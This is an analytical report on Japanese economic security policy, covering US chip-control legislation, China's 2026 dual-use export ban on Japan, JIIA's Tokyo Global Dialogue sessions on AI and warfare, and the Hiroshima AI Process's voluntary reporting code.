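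The Netherlands has led the opposition because of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," Sjoerdsma said, according to Xinhua. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the more commercial objection that the bill would hurt European industry. In early December, with the bill still not law, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

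Takayama discussed the bill in *From Crossfire to Pressure: The MATCH Act and Japan's Economic Security*, a comment dated 19 October 2026 and listed on JIIA's *Economic Security* page. In the oil dispute, companies elsewhere were caught in the crossfire between Washington and Beijing, whereas the MATCH Act would put pressure on allied governments. Under the Act, the United States would tell Japan to change its own law and would penalise Japanese companies if Japan did not. The contract clauses and background checks suggested in the June comment are little use here, because they cannot settle a dispute between Tokyo and Washington.

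Japan has some bargaining power. It has pledged about 550 billion dollars of investment in the United States, and the Institute of Geoeconomics notes that this includes production connected with wafer-cutting saws and advanced materials, which American chip factories need. Japan and the Netherlands are also founding members of Pax Silica, so the bill would threaten governments whose cooperation Washington has just asked for. Tokyo can use that argument, though the bill also suggests that membership offers little protection.

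### China's export controls on Japan

Takayama's next piece, *Export Controls on Japan: Current Status and the Challenges for Japan's Economic Security Policy*, appeared in the *Japan's Voices* series on 1 December 2026. JIIA files it under both China and economic security.

China banned certain dual-use exports to Japan on 6 January 2026, less than four weeks after the date on Takayama's *Outlook* chapter. The ban covers all dual-use items for military users, military purposes, and any other use that could help strengthen Japan's military capabilities, according to the announcement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Plans to Reimpose Rare Earth Export Controls on Japan*. The last category is the broadest because it could include much of ordinary industry. CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* lists rare earths, gallium, germanium and graphite among the affected materials, and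 links the dispute to Taiwan and to changes in Japan's security policy.

China says that civilian trade can continue under its restrictions, but Eiki Tagami writes in Brookings' *What lessons can be learned from Japan’s critical minerals strategy* that the wording leaves room for arbitrary enforcement. Many Japanese manufacturers hold stocks of critical minerals, so Tagami expects damage only if the restrictions last.

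Modern Diplomacy's *Japan Protests China’s Ban on Dual-Use Exports* (2026) cites estimates that three months of reduced rare earth exports could cost Japanese companies 4.2 billion dollars and take 0.11 per cent off annual GDP, and that a year could take off 0.43 per cent. These estimates are for a general cut in rare earth exports, which is broader than the written terms of China's ban. But on the day of the announcement, the state newspaper *China Daily* reported that Beijing was considering further rare earth restrictions, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The dispute is also less of an economic risk to China than it once would have been, because by the end of 2025 Japan took only about 4 per cent of China's goods exports and supplied about 6 per cent of its imports.

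The ban complicates Takayama's plan for partners to share materials. In its client advisory *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns companies to check whether their foreign subsidiaries are re-exporting Chinese technology to Japan, which it considers a high risk. A partner that sent Japan gallium refined in China might face the same risk, so sharing would work best with materials mined and refined outside China, which are in the shortest supply.

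### A Japanese toolmaker selling to China

Suppose a Japanese company makes machines for cleaning silicon wafers. It sells an older model to a memory-chip factory in China and has a contract to maintain it for five years. The model is too old to be on Japan's control list, so the company needs no licence.

If the MATCH Act became law and covered this model and this factory, the company would probably lose the business whatever Japan did. If Tokyo adopted the American rules, Japanese law would stop the sale and perhaps the maintenance. Otherwise, American controls would apply after the deadline, and the company would risk US penalties for continuing.

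A company that broke its contract to comply with an American law would be in much the same legal position in China as the banks and shippers in the oil dispute. The Chinese factory could sue if Beijing issued a similar order against the new American controls. A company obeying Japanese law in Japan would have a better defence, but Beijing could retaliate against Japan as a whole. Takayama's contract clause would help in a dispute with the customer but would not replace the lost income, so the proposal for trade insurance matters more to a company like this.

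The same company also needs motor magnets made with rare earths from China. Its supplier asks for proof that the end use is purely civilian, with records that Chinese officials can check. The company can easily provide this if it makes only cleaning machines, but if another division makes parts for military radar, the supplier may delay the order or refuse it. The company would then lose a customer in China because of American controls and find it harder to build machines for customers elsewhere because of Chinese controls.

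### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Opponents of the MATCH Act argue that it would defeat its own purpose. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that if ASML suddenly stopped deliveries or servicing, China's main memory chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, would produce less. Memory would then cost more for device makers and data centres, including those that American AI companies depend on. China could retaliate with its control of critical minerals, and its chipmakers would have more reason to buy Chinese tools.

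The usual reply is that China is trying to replace foreign tools anyway. Takayama's chapter supports this, since it describes self-sufficiency as a Chinese goal in its own right, and China does not yet fully control the advanced supply chains. On this view, selling more machines today would only help Chinese factories expand while Chinese toolmakers caught up.

This reply is convincing for the most advanced machines, which China has the most trouble copying, but weaker for the older equipment that the MATCH Act would add. Chinese toolmakers are already closer to making that equipment, and a ban would guarantee them customers with whom they could improve their products. Japan would lose revenue and some of its strategic indispensability, because a Chinese factory that has learned to do without Japanese machines gives Tokyo no leverage in the next dispute over rare earths.

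In a policy paper for RIETI, a research institute connected with Japan's industry ministry, Shiro Armstrong argues that defensive economic security policies may deepen Japan's problems and that openness would serve the country better. In his view, Japan's advantages are quality, trust, the rule of law and high environmental and social standards. China cannot quickly match these, and Chinese consumers want them too.

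Armstrong's argument counts against cutting off trade, but most of Takayama's recommendations do not require that. Japan could train engineers, share warnings and hold spare materials while still selling machines to China, and an economic order that rewards reliability would suit the strengths Armstrong lists. Openness alone did not prevent the January 2026 ban. The difficult choice is over equipment sales, where Washington wants Japan to give up business and Takayama recommends only flexibility.

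### AI in the work on China

Takayama writes little about AI itself. The *Outlook* chapter lists AI with quantum computing, biotechnology, steel and shipbuilding as technologies that underpin economic strength, and mentions the AI Action Plan and the dispute over AI chips. It does not discuss what Chinese or American AI models can do, or who uses them. The June comment is about oil, banks and sanctions and does not mention AI. The October and December pieces are about chipmaking equipment and export controls, which affect AI because companies need advanced chips to train large models.

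In fiscal 2024, JIIA's study group on China and the maritime order examined military-civil fusion, China's policy of channelling civilian technology into its armed forces, and state guidance funds, through which the government invests in start-ups and steers private money towards its priorities. Both make export controls harder to apply, because a Japanese exporter may be unable to tell whether a Chinese start-up is a purely civilian customer. The group also looked at smart ports, which use automation and shared data to move cargo. Foreign ports that buy these systems from China may come to depend on Chinese suppliers for maintenance and software.

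The group's most direct finding on AI concerns Chinese chatbots' refusals to discuss political topics. This matters for trade as well as propaganda, because a country that adopts a Chinese model for its low price may also get its political restrictions. Controls on chipmaking equipment don't affect models that China has already built.

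## AI diplomacy: the Tokyo Global Dialogue and the Hiroshima AI Process

JIIA held a public session devoted to AI at the sixth Tokyo Global Dialogue (TGD6), which took place at the Okura hotel in Tokyo on 29 and 30 January 2025. The conference's theme was "A Quest for Global Resilience", but much of the discussion was about Donald Trump, who had returned to office nine days earlier. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba spoke on the first evening, and the foreign minister co-hosted a reception.

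According to JIIA's business report for fiscal 2024, 39 people from 13 countries and regions spoke at the sixth Tokyo Global Dialogue. JIIA's *The 6th Tokyo Global Dialogue Event Report* (2025) gives about 40 speakers from 10. The institute also reported 400 people in the hall and 800 online, but these were the numbers invited and registered, so the actual audience may have been smaller.

### The panel on AI

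The session on AI and international peace and security lasted 75 minutes and was one of six public panels. Nobumasa Akiyama, the director of CDAST, moderated it. Akiyama published a book chapter on AI and nuclear deterrence in 2021, before he took that post.

JIIA's *The 6th Tokyo Global Dialogue Speakers* (2025) names three panellists. Izumi Nakamitsu is the UN's high representative for disarmament. Vipin Narang, a professor of nuclear security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held a senior Pentagon post covering nuclear, space and cyber policy until the previous August. Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat, co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that develops AI models. Ito was the only participant who worked for an AI company, and none came from a Chinese institution.

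JIIA's written summary, *The 6th Tokyo Global Dialogue Session 4* (2025), mostly records agreement and does not attribute views to individual speakers. One argument was that AI will not give any country lasting military dominance. New technologies gave the United States or the Soviet Union an advantage at times, but rarely upset the balance between them on their own. The counterargument was that better targeting and surveillance could widen the gap between countries with the technology and those without it.

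Both could be true, since the balance between two great powers can survive while smaller countries fall further behind. The Cold War comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the two superpowers never fought each other directly, and a temporary lead can decide a war fought before the lead disappears.

The panellists agreed that people must keep control of military AI, above all where nuclear weapons are involved. According to the summary, an international agreement on this is taking shape. The summary treats a human "in the loop" and "human control" as much the same thing, so it is unclear whether a person must approve each attack or only supervise.

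The panel also thought that most UN members see more risk than opportunity in AI because they have little experience using it. It therefore wanted international talks to include as many countries as possible. JIIA later told the ministry that many participants said they understood AI's role in international security better after the conference, but it gave no survey figures.

### Closed sessions and their sponsors

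TGD6 was the first Tokyo Global Dialogue at which companies sponsored some of the smaller sessions. The conference programme, JIIA's *The 6th Tokyo Global Dialogue* (2025), lists four of these, all invitation-only and not livestreamed. Three dealt with technology or economic security.

| Session | Keynote | Moderator | Panel | Named sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and drones in modern warfare | Keiichi Ichikawa, deputy national security adviser | Ken Jimbo, Keio University | Brendan Groves, Skydio; Kazuhiro Horie, Japan's defence procurement agency; Jakub Jakóbowski, Centre for Eastern Studies, Warsaw | Skydio |
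| Economic security | Minoru Kiuchi, economic security minister | Shin Oya, Sojitz Research Institute | Navin Girishankar and Victor Cha, CSIS; Shigeru Kitamura, former national security adviser; Shingo Kayama, Deloitte Tohmatsu | Deloitte Tohmatsu |
| Disinformation | None | Kyoko Kuwahara, JIIA | Jean-Christophe Boucher, University of Calgary; Ofer Fridman, King's College London | None |

JIIA's accounts of these sessions list the subjects discussed but no disagreements. The drone panel covered Ukraine's use of drones and AI, Chinese and Russian development, problems in the American supply chain, and how to secure a supply of drones for the Indo-Pacific.

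Skydio, an American drone maker, had a commercial interest in that last question because it would gain if Japan decided to buy from allies instead of China. Its chief legal officer sat on the panel with the technical head of the agency that buys equipment for Japan's armed forces. JIIA disclosed the sponsorship and described corporate support as a sign of the conference's good reputation. But companies may also value spending 90 minutes in a small room with the officials who make policy and buy equipment.

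A Deloitte partner firm similarly paid for the economic security session, and one of its executives took part. The speakers discussed how to make supply chains and technology more secure, and how Japan and the United States could cooperate.

At the disinformation session, speakers presented research that used AI tools to study Chinese and Russian information operations against Japan. The tools helped them identify hostile accounts and content, their target audiences and the narratives they spread. The panel then discussed how a government could use such findings to plan a response, carry it out and check the results. This kind of analysis can reveal what a foreign campaign is trying to do, but finding out whether anyone believed it requires other evidence, such as surveys.

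The previous summer, Kuwahara had discussed disinformation with foreign visitors, including an adviser to Taiwan's National Security Council, a researcher from the US National Defense University and journalists from four central African countries. Fridman and Kuwahara, who met on a JIIA panel, later wrote the November 2026 report on information defence together.

The session on drones ran at the same time as the fourth closed session, on nuclear strategy, so people interested in AI and nuclear weapons could not attend both.

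### The 2026 conference

The seventh Dialogue (TGD7) took place on 15 and 16 July 2026, almost 18 months after the sixth. JIIA's *The 7th Tokyo Global Dialogue* (2026) lists six main sessions and two closed ones, none of them about AI. Kenichiro Sasae mentioned AI briefly in his opening remarks, saying that nobody could be certain how it and other new technologies would change the international order, according to JIIA's *The 7th Tokyo Global Dialogue Opening*.

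Speakers on the first panel were more definite. According to JIIA's *The 7th Tokyo Global Dialogue Session 1*, they said that drones, AI, cyber operations and other technologies were fundamentally changing war and deterrence. This is hard to reconcile with the view expressed in 2025 that new technology rarely upsets the strategic balance on its own. Technology can change how armies fight without changing which side is stronger, but deterrence depends on what each side thinks it could win. JIIA's summaries do not compare the two views.

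In the session on economic power, speakers counted AI among the industries that matter for both growth and national security. Their main proposal, according to JIIA's *The 7th Tokyo Global Dialogue Session 3*, was for friendly countries to create "Trusted Markets". Governments would agree on common standards, combine their demand and coordinate purchases to give companies a large enough alternative to the Chinese market. JIIA's *The 7th Tokyo Global Dialogue Session 4* reports that another panel, on the national strategy the JIIA Platform is preparing, included AI among the capabilities Japan should strengthen. The summary does not specify which kinds of AI or how much to spend.

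Akiyama and Narang met again at a closed session on nuclear weapons. JIIA's *The 7th Tokyo Global Dialogue Breakout Session* mentions the growing influence of emerging technologies but does not name AI. It also does not mention human control over nuclear weapons, which the 2025 panel had called a priority.

### How the Hiroshima AI Process works

The Hiroshima AI Process, Japan's main diplomatic project on AI, began outside JIIA. The G7 leaders launched it at their summit in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, to agree on how companies should develop the most advanced AI systems.

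In October 2023 the G7 published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct that gives more practical advice on each one. The code asks developers to test their systems before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, protect them from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. It also asks them to check for particular dangers, such as a system making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to build. The code is voluntary, and the G7 cannot punish companies that do not follow it.

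The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs the reporting framework. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first reports from nineteen organisations appeared in 2025. A second version of the framework followed in 2026, with a simpler procedure to make it easier for smaller companies to take part.

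Countries outside the G7 can support the Process through its Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. The group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, with 190 participants. A month earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Japan would bring in more countries, including developing ones.

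The Process is still active in late 2026, but it is one of several forums. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Economic Diplomacy* describes separate AI partnerships with Southeast Asian countries, Central Asia and France. The French agreement, from April 2026, covers AI safety, AI for security and training in third countries. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and Japan sent Yohei Onishi, a parliamentary vice-minister, according to the ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026).

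### What JIIA has said about it

JIIA does not appear to have published a dedicated study of the Hiroshima AI Process. None of the 14 chapter titles in *Strategic Outlook 2025* is about AI governance. Yoshida's chapter on AI and drones recommends using the Process in Japan's aid to poorer countries but does not assess whether it works. JIIA's summaries of the AI panel at TGD6 and the main TGD7 sessions on strategy and economic power do not mention the Process.

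One likely reason is that JIIA approaches AI mainly through war, nuclear weapons and foreign propaganda, while the Process deals with how companies behave. The two overlap in places. CDAST's September 2024 disarmament course included lectures on chemical and biological weapons, and the lecturers would be well placed to judge whether companies' tests for weapons risks measure the right things.

### Does voluntary reporting change anything?

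Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that it started quickly. A treaty on advanced AI could take years to negotiate and would be hard to amend, whereas the OECD revised its framework within about a year of the first reports. Companies are also easier to compare when they answer the same questions. Once a company has publicly described its safety tests, its customers, investors and employees can ask whether it carries them out. Smaller developers can copy methods that work.

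One argument against the Hiroshima AI Process is that a company can take part without changing anything. Nineteen organisations is a small number, and those most willing to report may be the ones that already had safety procedures. A developer might learn a week before a launch that its model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. Under the code, it should reduce the risk, but the G7 cannot penalise it if it launches anyway. In its next report, the developer could describe its testing procedure accurately and leave out the result.

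The critics have the stronger case on the evidence so far. The published reports show that companies will answer questions, but we would need examples of developers delaying a release, adding a test or fixing a fault because of the Process to show that it works. The simpler second version may attract more companies but could also produce less detailed answers.

Reports would matter more if, for example, governments refused to buy AI from companies that had not filed one, or hired outside experts to check the answers. The "Trusted Markets" idea from TGD7 would suit this approach well because it combines common standards with coordinated government purchasing. However, the speakers were discussing economic security in general, and JIIA has not proposed linking the idea to the Hiroshima code. Ariga's plan for military AI also relies on incentives rather than promises.

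### Can the rules work without China?

China belongs to neither the G7 nor the Friends Group. Masaaki Taira, a former Japanese digital minister, argued in June 2026 that the world needs AI rules that include China, according to the Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026). The best argument for this view is that a dangerous model can harm people outside the country where it was built. If companies in G7 countries spend months on safety tests and their Chinese competitors do not, the careful companies may also lose customers and come under pressure to test less.

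The opposing argument is that waiting for China could mean having no rules, or rules so vague that everyone can sign them. A smaller group can agree on more detail, and if its members together buy enough AI, Chinese companies that want to sell to them would have to meet their standards. Their buying power would have less effect on models that people can download for free, and none on systems that China uses only at home. Including China would not guarantee agreement either, as the A Coruña summit on military AI showed.

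The two approaches can work together if governments use each for a different purpose. The G7 and its partners could set detailed requirements for products sold in their markets, and focus talks with China on a few dangers that threaten both sides, such as the use of AI in nuclear command or in developing biological weapons.

JIIA's conferences offer some support for each approach. The AI panel in 2025 wanted a forum that was as inclusive as possible, which fits the UN better than the G7. The opening panel at JIIA's 2026 conference heard that countries such as Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and Canada could start writing practical rules on advanced technology without waiting for international institutions to reform. That panel discussed strategy in general and included a Chinese scholar, Shen Dingli of the Grandview Institution and Fudan University. These were the views of invited speakers,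 and JIIA has not adopted either as its position on AI governance.
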